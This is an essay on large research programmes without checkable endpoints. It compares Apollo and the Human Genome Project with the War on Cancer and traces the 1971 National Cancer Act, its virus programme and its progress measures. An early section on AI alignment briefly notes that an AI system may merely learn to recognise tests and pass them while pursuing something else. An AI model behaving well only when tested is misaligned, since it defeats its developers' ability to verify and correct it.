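# Large research programmes without a definable endpoint, from the War on Cancer to the Human Brain Project and AI alignment

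## What it means for a research programme to have no endpoint

A mission-oriented research programme is research that a government, foundation or company funds to reach a stated goal. The best-known examples are the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which put people on the Moon. Both of these American programmes finished. Many similarly ambitious programmes have a mission, a budget and sometimes a deadline, but no agreed test of when the work is done. In 1971 the United States began a national programme to conquer cancer. In 2013 the European Commission started funding the Human Brain Project, whose founders hoped to simulate a human brain in a computer. In 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problems of keeping very capable AI systems under human direction.

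These programmes lack an endpoint, meaning a condition for being finished that is stated beforehand and that outsiders can check. It needs to be stated beforehand because people can nearly always find some description of the results afterwards that fits the goal. Outsiders need to be able to check it because otherwise funders have to take the word of the programme's own scientists on whether they have succeeded.

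### Apollo and the Human Genome Project

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth" before the end of the decade, as NASA quotes him. Anyone with a television could check the result. NASA's *Kennedy Giving Historic Speech to Congress* dates the achievement to 10:56 p.m. on 20 July 1969, when Neil Armstrong stepped onto the surface. Kennedy's goal also included the return, and the crew splashed down on 24 July, but there has been little reason to dispute the four-day difference.

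Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) say in *Public R&D and social challenges* that reaching the objective signalled the end of both the Manhattan and Apollo programmes. After Apollo met its objective, NASA landed five more crews on the Moon before it stopped in December 1972.

The Human Genome Project, an international effort launched in 1990 to read the sequence of human DNA, had a more technical endpoint. Its scientists aimed to finish 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome to an accuracy of 99.99%. By April 2003 they had finished 99% of it to that accuracy, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Information Archive*. Oak Ridge's *Human Genome Project* defines finished sequence as having fewer than one error per 10,000 letters, and gaps only where the technology of the day could not reliably resolve the sequence. Other scientists could check the accuracy by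 sequencing a stretch again and counting the errors.

This endpoint was a convention. Measured against the whole genome rather than only the gene-containing part, coverage was a little over 92%, according to yourgenome's *When was the Human Genome Project completed?* Genome Biology's *Human genome project completed* (2003) called the sequence "not completely complete", and Francis Collins, who led the American side, described the moment as the end of the "high-throughput phase". Another consortium published the first sequence without gaps in 2022, though it lacked the Y chromosome. The 2003 announcement was still true, because the scientists had said which part they would cover and how accurately. They had also left out of the endpoint what they could not promise, including cures and an explanation of what the genes do.

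Before they finished, the genome scientists judged their progress by milestones and indicators, which almost every large programme has. A milestone is a dated intermediate result by which people judge progress towards a larger aim, such as the project's map of 3,000 genetic markers, ready in September 1994. An indicator is a quantity that a programme reports regularly as a sign of progress, such as the cost of sequencing one letter of DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Human Genome Project Results* gives that cost as under nine cents, against a target of under 25 cents.

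### Three defects

The goals "conquer cancer", "understand the brain" and "solve alignment" lack an endpoint, although they sound like the same type of goal as a Moon landing. The main reason is different for each.

There is no agreed point at which a programme to "understand the brain" would be finished. One neuroscientist might mean a complete wiring diagram, another a simulation that behaves like a brain, another a theory of how cells produce thought. A programme could achieve any one of these without getting closer to the others. Better instruments do not resolve this, because people have yet to agree on what the instruments should measure.

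AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It arises because developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. A system that scores well in training may have learned something other than what its developers intended.

In AI alignment, people can describe the finished state, at least roughly, but have no accepted way to measure it. An aligned system would do what its developers and users intend, even in situations nobody tested and when nobody is checking. Testers see only how a system behaves in tests, and a system that has learned the intended aim can produce the same results as one that has merely learned to recognise a test. Alignment researchers also disagree about whose intentions should count and how reliable a system must be, so they share some of brain research's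 difficulty in defining the finished state.

Cancer deaths can be counted, so a government can replace the vague goal of "conquering" cancer with a death rate to reach by a certain year. But the research programme controls only part of what changes that rate. Smoking habits and access to screening and treatment also affect it, so the rate can fall while the laboratories produce little, or stay the same while they produce a great deal. Foray and colleagues see this limited control as a main difference between Apollo and most of today's social problems. The agency that paid for the Moon rocket also used it, whereas a new treatment or energy source needs many other parties to adopt it, and they may have paid for none of the research. It also has to compete with older technologies backed by powerful economic interests.

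The three problems are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. People who cannot say what "done" means have to debate it and choose a definition. People who can describe it but not measure it need better tests. If a programme controls only part of the outcome, its funders can either give it more powers or judge it by something closer to its own work.

A deadline does not fix these defects. Without the landing, Kennedy's sentence would have contained only a date, and on that date there would have been nothing to check. A budget does not fix them either, though *Does Science Policy Matter?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the interested public treats budget increases as surrogates for progress towards social goals, with cancer research as its example. The genome scientists finished two years early and considerably under budget, which is meaningful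 only because they had fixed what they would deliver. A programme without an endpoint cannot finish early. It continues until the time or the money runs out, and then its leaders and critics argue about what it achieved.

### The Moon and the ghetto

Shortly before the launch of Apollo 11 in July 1969, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy arrived with a group of poor black families and told NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, that the government could better spend the money on feeding people. Paine replied that poverty "makes the Apollo program look like child's play", according to a newspaper report quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*. The complaint was already common. *NASA and the Explosive 1960s*, an Edge Effects interview with the historian Neil Maher, recounts that the saying "If we can put a man on the moon…" caught on well before anyone had walked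 there.

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson turned the saying into a research question, asking why a country could organise a Moon landing but not solve the problems of its poorest neighbourhoods. He thought the obvious answer, a lack of political will, was incomplete, because people did not know how to solve many of these problems.

Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, tried to explain why that ignorance lasts. Money accounts for some of it. Drug companies, for example, neglect certain tropical diseases because the patients are poor. But many wants go unmet even though a firm could make a good profit by meeting them. Fields that advance quickly also tend to rest on a strong applied science, but this doesn't explain why those sciences are strong.

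His tentative answer, which reverses the usual order, is that people build a strong science where they can already run well-defined experiments on a technology and get "sharp and reliable feedback". To do this, they must be able to isolate the technology from its surroundings and test it in a laboratory. What works there must also work outside, and researchers must be able to describe it exactly enough for others to repeat it and build on it.

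One of his examples is lime juice, which prevented scurvy among sailors long before anyone knew about vitamins. It was a definite substance, a sailor could hardly take it wrongly, and the benefit was plain. The results of a teaching method, by contrast, depend on the teacher, the other children in the room and what happens at home. Methods that succeed in an experimental school have consistently been hard to reproduce elsewhere, and their lasting effects may take many years to show.

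Cancer falls on both sides of Nelson's distinction. He noted that medicine had found cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not for breast or prostate cancer. Breast cancer especially interested him because its treatments were physical things of a kind that usually improves, yet doctors kept disputing which of them worked because they lacked persuasive evidence.

A rival explanation is that human behaviour is more complex than machinery. Nelson did not reject this, but he preferred his own account because it leads people to ask whether they can change the conditions. Factory owners did so when they broke work into explicit routines and then mechanised it, which let engineers experiment and make improvements. Schools could do this to some extent, though he doubted that many people would want them to go far. He called his analysis very preliminary, and his evidence was mostly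 comparisons between cases. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) returned to the contrast between medicine and schooling and added global warming as a problem for which people badly need new technology but have found it hard to achieve.

His argument bears on endpoints fairly directly. Where researchers can tell whether a small change has helped, someone can often tell whether the whole job is finished. Where small changes give no clear result, a crisper mission statement will not do much good. Nelson and the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz came close to this in an article in *Nature* in 2008, which Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises. They gave three conditions under which research can be expected to solve a social problem quickly:

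- The technology itself embodies most of the link between cause and effect, as a vaccine does.
- People can assess its effects by relatively uncontroversial criteria.
- The research improves a standard technical core that already exists.

In their view, vaccines meet all three conditions and methods for teaching children to read meet none. They advised funders to describe programmes that fail the conditions as fundamental research, which may succeed only in the long term and has a significant chance of failure.

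### The case for a broad mission

Programmes without an endpoint can still merit government funding. Foray and colleagues reject the Apollo programme as a model for problems such as climate change, and recommend long-run programmes that back many technologies at once instead of seeking one breakthrough. Nobody can predict which path will work, so they argue that the untidiness that frustrates people monitoring such a programme is a strength. They also recommend keeping its direction and funding stable, and call shifting goals and funding a crucial weakness of American energy research.

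A broad mission can also hold a coalition together. Foray and colleagues describe a long struggle over the US National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research. Members of Congress and disease lobbies have often favoured work aimed narrowly at treatments. Many biomedical scientists answer that nobody can find effective cures without first understanding the disease and the body. Both camps can support a budget for "health", whereas a precise endpoint might force a choice between them and lose the programme one camp's support. The drawback is that coalitions last. Foray and colleagues observe that defence research creates constituencies that press for continued spending.

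A fixed endpoint still leaves researchers free to choose their methods. Kennedy's sentence about the Moon landing didn't mention rockets, and NASA spent more than a year deciding how to make the trip. This weakens the argument that broad missions are valuable because they leave room to change course. A broad mission also protects the freedom to change the aim itself, which researchers sometimes need. The genome project's planners revised their first five-year plan in 1993 because the work had gone unexpectedly well. The organisers of the Automotive X Prize, a contest for highly fuel-efficient cars, revised the criteria for winning several times, although a prize is supposed to name its target in advance.

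### Judging a programme without an endpoint

A funder who accepts a broad mission has to rely on milestones and indicators, which encourage goal substitution, where a programme replaces its original aim with one that is easier to reach or measure. For example, the managers of a literacy campaign might end up counting the computers they have put in classrooms. Nelson saw something similar in his own field, economics, where researchers can be precise only by turning to questions far simpler than the ones they care about. A narrower aim is not always a loss. The genome scientists also had a narrow aim, but they stated it openly before they claimed success. The harder cases are programmes that change their aim partway through without changing their name.

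A stopping rule is a condition, agreed in advance, for closing a project or ending its funding. A funder and a laboratory might agree, for instance, to end work on a new brain sensor if no prototype records from 1,000 cells within three years. Such a rule does not require an endpoint, because people can often tell that one approach has failed without being able to say what success for the whole field would be.

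A final question is what would have happened without the programme. A private company, Celera, was sequencing the human genome at the same time as the public project, so part of the sequence would probably have existed anyway, though perhaps not free for everyone to use. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* asks whether people are better off with large presidential science projects, and whether the projects were necessary at all. Even a programme with a perfect endpoint leaves these questions open. Part of the answer is fairly clear for the Moon landing, since no private firm was going to pay for one in the 1960s. The answer is much harder to establish for a fall in cancer deaths that is spread over decades and in which doctors, tax officials and drug companies all played some part.

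## How the National Cancer Act of 1971 was won and what it set up

When President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971, the federal government had been paying for cancer research for decades. Congress had founded the National Cancer Institute in 1937, and it later became one of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Act gave the institute far more money and direct access to the White House. NIH's leaders and most biomedical scientists had opposed the legislation, which a small group of private citizens had put on the agenda. Rettig (1977), in *Cancer Crusade*, reconstructed the group's campaign from official documents and more than sixty interviews.

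### Mary Lasker and her friends

Mary Lasker, a New York philanthropist, organised the group. She had built a dress-pattern business during the Depression and then married Albert Lasker, a millionaire advertising man who died of cancer in 1952. In 1943 she asked the American Society for the Control of Cancer, a charity run mostly by doctors, how much it spent on research, and learned that it spent nothing. Within a few years the Laskers and their business friends had renamed it the American Cancer Society, forced out its managing director and directed more than a fifth of the money from its 1945 fund drive to research.

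She then turned to the federal budget. She cultivated the chairmen of the committees that set NIH's funding and supplied them with "citizen witnesses", eminent doctors who asked for more money than the administration had requested. The witness for cancer was usually Sidney Farber of Boston, who in the late 1940s had discovered that antifolate drugs worked against acute leukaemia in children. NIH's budget rose from $213 million in fiscal 1957 to $1.4 billion ten years later.

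Lasker and NIH both wanted more money for research, but they took opposite sides in a long dispute over whether to spend it on basic biology or on treatments. A medical committee advising the government had written in 1945 that "discovery cannot be achieved by directive," and most academic scientists still thought so in 1970. Farber complained that laboratory results were far ahead of their use on patients. Lasker's circle wanted directed research on particular diseases, with doctors and laboratory scientists working together in large centres.

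She came close to getting such centres in 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission on heart disease, cancer and stroke at her urging. The commission proposed a national network with 20 cancer centres. The American Medical Association, which feared government medicine, persuaded Johnson to weaken the plan, and cancer received only 8% of the resulting programme's money. Her allies concluded that cancer research needed its own organisation.

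Meanwhile NIH's growth had stopped. The cancer institute's appropriation went from $183 million in fiscal 1968 to $190 million in fiscal 1970, which was a cut after inflation. In 1969 the institute ordered its staff to kill 380 research monkeys, a year or two before the experiment on them was likely to yield useful results. Lasker's best allies in Congress had also died or retired.

### From an advertisement to a Senate panel

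Lasker took her new theme from a 1968 book by Solomon Garb, a doctor in Denver, who argued that the country should make a cure for cancer a national goal, as it had done with space flight. Garb also admired the space agency for reporting directly to the President. Lasker sent copies of the book to her friends, then formed the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer with Garb, Farber and others. The committee had the same address as her foundation.

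On 9 December 1969 the committee ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". It also ran in the *Washington Post* that day, according to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*. Luke Quinn, a retired air force colonel who lobbied for Lasker in Washington, wrote the text. He quoted Farber, who said "We are so close to a cure for cancer" and that only the will, money and planning of the Moon programme were missing. Quinn also asked, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?", which was six and a half years away.

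Lasker also needed a sponsor in Congress, and found one in Ralph Yarborough, a Texas Democrat who had just become chairman of the Senate committee responsible for health. He remembered cancer experts testifying that a billion dollars a year would reveal the cause and cure within a decade. In March 1970, while Yarborough was planning an outside panel, Lasker had lunch with NIH's two most senior scientists. As they left, she asked whether they would mind if she and her allies "get you some more money for cancer," and neither knew what she meant.

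The Senate approved Yarborough's Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer on 27 April 1970, with a budget of $250,000. According to the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*, it had 26 members, half of them scientists or doctors and half lay people. Lasker chose many of them. Farber and Garb were members, along with her old friends from advertising and the Cancer Society. Because the panel's report would have to become law under a Republican President, she and the oil heir Laurance Rockefeller also recruited prominent Republican businessmen. One was Elmer Bobst, a drug company executive and close friend of Nixon.

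Another was Benno Schmidt, who became the chairman. He ran J. H. Whitney & Co., a New York venture-capital firm, and chaired the board of a leading cancer hospital. He thought the crucial issues were organisational rather than technical, and he intended to settle them himself. In mid-September 1970 he and the panel's staff decided to recommend taking cancer research out of NIH. When the members discussed it a few days later, only five were in favour. Schmidt spent the following weeks persuading the scientists in small meetings, and on 7 October the full panel accepted the main points of his draft, although nobody on the panel had consulted the leaders of NIH.

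The panel presented its report on 4 December and made three recommendations:

- Congress should create a National Cancer Authority, independent of NIH, whose mission would be "the conquest of cancer at the earliest possible time".
- The country should have a comprehensive national plan for cancer research.
- The cancer budget should rise from $230 million in fiscal 1971 to $400 million the next year, and to between $800 million and $1 billion by fiscal 1976.

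The wording of the second recommendation hid a disagreement between the panel's staff director and its scientists. The director, Robert Sweek, had come from the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor programme and wanted to use engineers' methods of planning and contracting. This alarmed the scientists, who had phrases such as "centralized control" struck from the draft. One member told Rettig, "We fudged the issue."

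The panel's scientists finished their part of the report in November, after the members had agreed on the main recommendations. The scientists listed 103 promising research areas, from viruses to immunology, and admitted many gaps in basic knowledge. Their lists were a reasonable argument for spending more, but they didn't point to a cure by any particular year, and critics noticed that the bold recommendations didn't follow from them.

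### Nixon takes up the cause

Yarborough had lost his seat by then, and Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts had taken over health legislation. The White House regarded Kennedy as a possible opponent in the 1972 election. Nixon's budget officials had been planning another tight budget for medical research, but Schmidt and Bobst lobbied the President directly, and his staff did not want Kennedy to get the credit for such a popular cause. In his State of the Union address on 22 January 1971, Nixon asked for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer. He called for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". Three days later Kennedy and the Republican senator Jacob Javits introduced a bill based on the panel's report.

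The historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler, interviewed by KFF Health News, thinks Nixon embraced the cause mainly to take it away from future rivals. Rettig gives a similar account but also credits the Republican businessmen and Nixon's science adviser, who had heard that NIH could use the extra money.

### Who promised a cure by 1976

People later remembered the Act as a promise to cure cancer in time for the bicentennial. The date came from earlier documents.

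| Date | Document | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 1969 | Citizens Committee's advertisement | A question: why not try to conquer cancer by the country's 200th birthday? |
| 4 March 1970 | House resolution by John Rooney | A national crusade "to be accomplished by 1976" |
| 25 March 1970 | Yarborough's proposal for the panel | A request for the steps needed to achieve cures for the major forms of cancer by 1976 |
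| 4 December 1970 | The panel's report | Conquest "at the earliest possible time", with a budget projected to fiscal 1976 |
| 22 January 1971 | Nixon's address | A campaign "to find a cure for cancer", with no date |
| 23 December 1971 | National Cancer Act | No date for any medical result |

The plainest promise came from Congress, in a resolution that both chambers adopted unanimously in the summer of 1970, after slight amendment. It expressed the opinion of Congress and was not binding. Rooney, one of the most feared budget cutters in Washington, had introduced it at the request of his friend Quinn, who had written the advertisement.

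Rettig remarks that nobody in Congress, the cancer institute, the Cancer Society or the panel called the date preposterous. Scientists outside these groups also kept quiet. Everyone who wanted more money for cancer could benefit from the resolution without being held responsible for it.

Some officials tried to lower expectations early in 1971. Edward David, Nixon's science adviser, warned that results might take 10, 20 or even 50 years. Nixon told Congress in February that the space programme had been a technological challenge, whereas medicine still needed scientific breakthroughs that money often could not force. The Surgeon General, Jesse Steinfeld, spoke of a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration". All three were in effect contradicting the resolution, but in Rettig's account of those months none of them mentions or retracts the 1976 date. Farber, asked in March whether conquering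 cancer was a realistic goal, said he had no doubt that it was, but now spoke of "vast inroads" in a relatively short time.

Despite the cautions, many people thought a cure would arrive within five years, KFF Health News reports. Ned Sharpless, who directed the cancer institute at the law's fiftieth anniversary, called the Act visionary and also "very naive". "Naive" fits the resolution better than the Act, though the senators who worked on the bill were optimistic too, reporting a consensus that researchers were "within striking distance" of a basic understanding of cancer cells.

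### A space agency for cancer

Kennedy's bill included the independent authority, which became the main dispute of 1971. Its backers wanted to reduce bureaucracy. Schmidt counted six levels of officials above the cancer institute's director, and said they caused delay and made responsibility unclear. Government auditors confirmed in March that the institute was slow to award grants and contracts. The backers also wanted cancer to have priority, whereas NIH's director had to weigh it against heart disease, arthritis and everything else. R. Lee Clark, who ran a large cancer hospital in Houston, told senators that results should matter more than a tidy organisation chart. The panel pointed out that the government had set up a separate agency when it really wanted an atomic bomb or a Moon landing.

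Opponents replied that cancer was a different kind of problem. John Cooper, who spoke for the medical schools, said biologists had nothing like the scientific understanding behind Apollo and the Manhattan Project. Robert Marston, NIH's director, argued that cancer research would need the work of virologists, immunologists and cell biologists in other institutes, even if they weren't studying cancer. If Congress took the cancer institute out of NIH, the cancer institute and the other institutes would lose their connections with each other.

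One senator asked whether an effort the size of the space programme over the previous ten years would have conquered cancer. "Absolutely no," Marston said, explaining that with the knowledge of 1961 the government would have put the money in the wrong places. This is a good answer to the Apollo comparison, because a large budget can't supply the knowledge of where to spend it. But it does not show that cancer research had to stay in NIH, since an independent authority could also have funded basic biology, as Kennedy and several of the panel's scientists insisted. Schmidt replied that he had only ever meant the space agency as a model of organisation. Rettig observes that this let the panel use the comparison only where it persuaded people.

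Philip Lee, a former health official, also predicted that advocates for heart disease would want their own authority within a year, followed by those for arthritis or mental retardation. The medical director of the American Heart Association then testified that his organisation would choose one if given the chance. James Kelly, a former comptroller of the health department, thought an independent agency would not gain the financial freedom its supporters hoped for, because the President and Congress would still decide its funding. James Shannon, who had led NIH through its years of growth, feared a programme in the hands of "uncritical zealots" and experts in advertising, which everyone took to mean Lasker's circle.

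The scientists had interests at stake too. In fiscal 1969 federal agencies gave medical schools $770 million, including $540 million for research. Kennedy pressed Cooper on whether the schools were just protecting that income. Cooper said he worried about the kind of research rather than the amount, because a new authority might prefer contracts for directed work to grants for scientists' own ideas. Meanwhile the panel lost its unanimity when Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate and its best-known scientist, withdrew his support for a separate agency. He now thought the real obstacle was the health department above NIH, and that reformers should strengthen NIH as a whole.

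Neither side argued from much evidence. According to Rettig, the March hearings did not examine in detail the administrative problems that the new agency was supposed to solve. Opponents did not challenge the panel's claim that cancer science was ready for a major effort, although many knowledgeable scientists privately doubted it. They seem to have judged that nobody could win that argument in public. Congress therefore spent months debating where to put the programme and rarely discussed whether its goal was achievable.

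### The compromise

In April Nixon's health department proposed a cancer bureau inside NIH. In May the President announced his own programme, and his supporters introduced a bill for it. The Senate committee rewrote the bill to be close to Kennedy's plan. The new version put a Cancer Conquest Agency within NIH, but its director would report directly to the President. The senators accepted that complete separation from NIH could harm medical research as a whole, and hoped this arrangement would satisfy both sides. The Senate passed the bill by 79 votes to 1 on 7 July.

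The House held its own four weeks of hearings and passed a different bill by 350 to 5 in November. A joint committee negotiated the final text in December. The act created no new agency. The National Cancer Institute stayed in NIH, and its director continued to report to NIH's director, with one important exception.

### What the law set up

The exception was the budget. Each year the institute's director sends an estimate for the whole cancer programme directly to the President, who passes it to Congress. The health secretary and NIH's director may comment on it but may not change it. This "bypass budget", as officials call it, was meant to stop each layer of the department from trimming the request on its way up, as had happened in the 1960s. Kelly's objection still applied, since the institute could ask for any amount but the President and Congress would decide how much it received.

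Congress set up a three-member President's Cancer Panel, including at least two scientists or doctors, to monitor the programme. The panel had to meet at least twelve times a year, publish transcripts, evaluate the programme annually and report any "delays or blockages" to the President immediately. This gave the cancer programme some of the presidential attention that a separate agency would have had.

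The National Cancer Advisory Board was a larger body with more routine duties. The President appointed 18 members, no more than 12 of whom could be scientists or doctors, and five government officials sat with them. The board advised the director and reviewed grants above $35,000. Lasker became one of its first members. The President now also appointed the directors of the cancer institute and NIH. This gave the cancer director more standing, but he served the President while reporting to another presidential appointee.

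Congress authorised 15 new centres for clinical research, training and the demonstration of new treatments, roughly what Farber and Clark had wanted since 1964. Each could receive up to $5 million a year, excluding construction, for three years, and the funding could be extended only after a scientific review. The director could also award contracts, work with industry and build an international data bank. The institute had to use NIH's existing panels of outside experts as far as possible to judge research proposals, which mattered a great deal to scientists.

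Congress authorised $400 million for research in fiscal year 1972, $500 million in 1973 and $600 million in 1974. The 1972 figure matched what Schmidt's panel had asked for. Congress also authorised $90 million over the three years for cancer control, meaning work with state health agencies on prevention, diagnosis and treatment, which brought the total to $1.59 billion. These amounts were ceilings, and Congress still had to vote the actual money each year.

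### The Act's purpose as an endpoint

In the text that the National Cancer Institute reproduces, the Act's purpose is to "enlarge the authorities" of the institute and NIH "in order to advance the national effort against cancer". Congress stated this purpose beforehand, and outsiders could check that the authorities grew, which happened when the law took effect. But advancing the effort has no defined endpoint. Any progress would count, and arguably so would hiring more scientists, even if they made no progress. The Act does not use the word "conquest", which appeared in the panel's title and in Kennedy's bill.

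Yarborough's request for cures for the major forms of cancer by 1976 was nearer to an endpoint. "Cure" and "major" needed definitions, but anyone could have seen in 1976 that the programme had missed. Congress was right to leave that date out of the law, but it could have set a more modest target. Farber, for example, had told senators that doctors could raise the cure rate from a third of patients to a half if everyone received the diagnosis and treatment available at the best centres. Kennedy's original bill had required a plan with time schedules and cost estimates for its main parts. The final Act requires an annual report and a fresh five-year plan each year, but no schedule for any result.

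The Act required the Advisory Board to report every January on progress towards the programme's "objectives" but did not list them, so the people running the programme would have to. Congress also set no conditions for ending or cutting the programme, although there were opportunities to do so when the authorisations ended in 1974 and when the centres came up for review every three years.

Later verdicts depended on whether people had in mind the Act or Rooney's resolution, which had set a date for the conquest of cancer. The National Cancer Institute's *The 1971 National Cancer Act* (2004) describes the legislators' vision, a broad national programme to speed up research and its use for patients, as "largely realized". That is reasonable by the wording of the Act. The fact sheet also credits the Act with making the conquest of cancer a "national crusade", a phrase from Rooney's resolution,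 but omits the resolution's date. Critics in the late 1970s remembered the date, and some called the war on cancer a "medical Vietnam".

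## What the War on Cancer delivered, and how its results were measured

The National Cancer Act left it to the programme's managers to write the objectives. The National Cancer Institute and outside scientists drew these up in the National Cancer Program Plan. The plan contained a national goal, objectives, the main research approaches for reaching them and an estimate of the resources needed, according to an official notice in the trade newsletter The Cancer Letter (*Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*, 1974). The institute intended to revise the plan continuously as findings came in. It also wanted a contractor to categorise the country's cancer research, including projects the institute did not fund.

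Such a plan can show managers which areas nobody is working on. It can't serve as an endpoint, because managers can rewrite an objective before anyone finds that they have missed it. The estimates did not bind the government either. For fiscal 1975 the institute asked for $750 million, the full amount Congress had authorised, and the White House budget office cut the request to $600 million.

### The search for a cancer virus

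The institute had been planning research in this way since 1964, when it started a programme on viruses and leukaemia that it later renamed the Special Virus Cancer Program. Scientists knew of several viruses that caused tumours in animals. If a virus also caused cancer in people, a vaccine might prevent it. This prospect made virus research the part of cancer research that most resembled an engineering project, although nobody had yet shown that any virus caused cancer in people.

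The historian Robin Scheffler, in a Cancer History Project interview, says the managers borrowed their methods from the Defense Department and NASA. They drew the route to a vaccine as a flow chart. A former director of the institute recalled in The Cancer Letter that the virus programme already had its first $10 million when his superior asked for a plan, which he and two colleagues wrote in three weeks.

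The programme paid for research mostly by contract, which meant that the institute chose the work and hired laboratories to do it. With grants, it chose among scientists' own proposals. Contracts suit buying things that can be specified in advance, such as purified viruses or laboratory animals, but are less obviously suited to making discoveries. They were also slower than grants. Frank Rauscher, who directed the institute from 1972 to 1976, complained that following up a new lead took 12 to 14 months by contract and nine by grant (The Cancer Letter, *NCI Needs To Move Quicker On Funding Hot New Leads, Rauscher Says*).

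By 1973 so many scientists were criticising the programme that the National Cancer Advisory Board asked a committee under the biologist Norton Zinder to review it. The committee reported in March 1974 that in one year the programme had spent $42 million on 131 contracts, while the institute's virology grants outside the programme came to $7 million for 100 projects. The average contract was more than four times as large as the average grant. Members of the groups that reviewed contracts generally held well-funded contracts themselves, and until June 1973 contractors often sat on the committee that reviewed their own contracts. Contracts were renewed almost automatically, which the committee thought partly explained why some of the work was poor. Capable scientists outside the programme could not always get its research materials.

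Zinder's committee also noticed that the programme's targets had become "fuzzy" since 1964 while its funds kept growing, so that it "seems to have become an end in itself", as one would expect of a programme with no stopping rule. The committee did not recommend closing it. Its members thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers and that the institute was spending about the right amount. They recommended ending every existing contract within three years, opening the money to competition and filling more than half of each review group with people from outside the institute. In their reply of June 1974, the institute's officials saw the basic issue as whether contracts were the best way to pay for the research (reproduced in Cancer History Project, 1974).

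The argument soon widened to the whole cancer programme. The Cancer Letter reported that the Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria charged on national television in 1974 that the war on cancer was being funded at the expense of basic research, and that members of the Advisory Board partly agreed. In a report on the National Cancer Institute's website, the President's Cancer Panel said it also heard the "opposite and equally vehement" complaint that too much money went to basic research and too little to patients. Nobody had defined what the programme had to achieve, so neither side could show that the balance of spending was wrong.

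### What the virus research found

The virus programme did not produce the vaccine its planners wanted. Scheffler estimates that the institute spent more than $6.5 billion (in 2017 dollars) on cancer viruses over 15 years, more than the Human Genome Project cost, according to IrishHealthPro.

The most important result was nearly the reverse of what the planners expected. Rous sarcoma virus causes tumours in chickens because it carries a gene called *src*. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues reported that healthy chickens have a closely related gene in their own DNA. The virus had picked up its copy from a bird. Cancer could therefore start when something damaged a cell's own genes, with no virus involved. Biologists call the healthy versions proto-oncogenes and the cancer-causing versions oncogenes, and they soon found many more. In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission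 Possible?*, Craig Thompson, then head of the New York cancer hospital, says that nobody in 1971 would have expected this discovery within ten years.

The oncogene theory seems to have owed something to planning as well as luck. *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) connects it to the institute's preparations for a vaccine, in which its scientists had to satisfy both experimental and administrative standards. The original idea that viruses cause human cancer was also partly right. *Viral oncogenesis in cancer*, a review article, dates the discovery of HTLV-1, a virus linked to a human leukaemia, to 1980 and the identification of two papillomaviruses in cervical cancer to 1983.

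HTLV-1 and HIV are both retroviruses, which copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. When AIDS appeared in the 1980s, researchers already knew how to grow and study such viruses. David Korn, who chaired the Advisory Board from 1984 to 1990, credited the cancer programme's spending on virology and pharmacology with the rapid identification of HIV and with showing that AZT, the first AIDS drug, worked. His statement appears in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a set of anniversary statements by people who had run the programme or helped to create it. Korn used the example to argue against targeting basic research at particular diseases, but much of this virology had been targeted at cancer.

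Virus research also contributed to genetic engineering. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how the biochemist Paul Berg proposed a method for joining pieces of DNA in a 1970 grant application to the American Cancer Society. He worked with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours. Berg's application came before the Act, but the Act sped up research on tumour viruses.

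These results changed how the programme's leaders described it. Arthur Upton, who directed the National Cancer Institute from 1977 to 1979, often had to explain why the programme had not progressed as fast as Apollo. He answered that the basic science was still missing, as opponents of a separate cancer agency had told Congress in 1971. His successor, Vincent DeVita, wrote in 1991 that the hope of success by 1976 had been too optimistic "and everyone knew that", although hardly anyone had said so when Congress adopted the date.

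### Three ways to measure progress

Richard Nixon also contributed to the 1991 collection, writing that the cancer death rate had risen moderately since he signed the Act, while the survival rate had risen dramatically. Both statements were true, and they show why people could disagree about whether the country was winning.

There are three common measures:

- Incidence is the number of new cases that doctors diagnose each year per 100,000 people.
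- Five-year survival is the percentage of patients who are alive five years after diagnosis. Statisticians often report relative survival, which compares patients with people of the same age in the general population.
- The age-adjusted death rate is the number of cancer deaths per 100,000 people a year, recalculated for a fixed age structure.

Bailar and Smith (1986), in *Progress Against Cancer?*, set them side by side.

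| Measure | Years | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 1962–1982 | 278,562 | 433,795 | up 56% |
| Deaths per 100,000, unadjusted | 1962–1982 | 151.0 | 188.8 | up 25% |
| Deaths per 100,000, age-adjusted | 1962–1982 | 170.2 | 185.1 | up 9% |
| New cases per 100,000, age-adjusted | 1973–1981 | 368.2 | 399.4 | up 8% |
| Five-year relative survival, white patients | 1973–1978 | 46.8% | 49.2% | up 2.4 points |

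Age adjustment matters because cancer mostly kills older people. Suppose that 50 in every 100,000 people under 65 die of cancer each year, and 1,000 in every 100,000 older people. If a tenth of the population is in the older group, the overall rate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 145 per 100,000. If the older share doubles to a fifth, the overall rate rises to 240, although the rate in each age group hasn't changed. To avoid this, statisticians calculate every year's overall rate using the same age shares, called a standard population.

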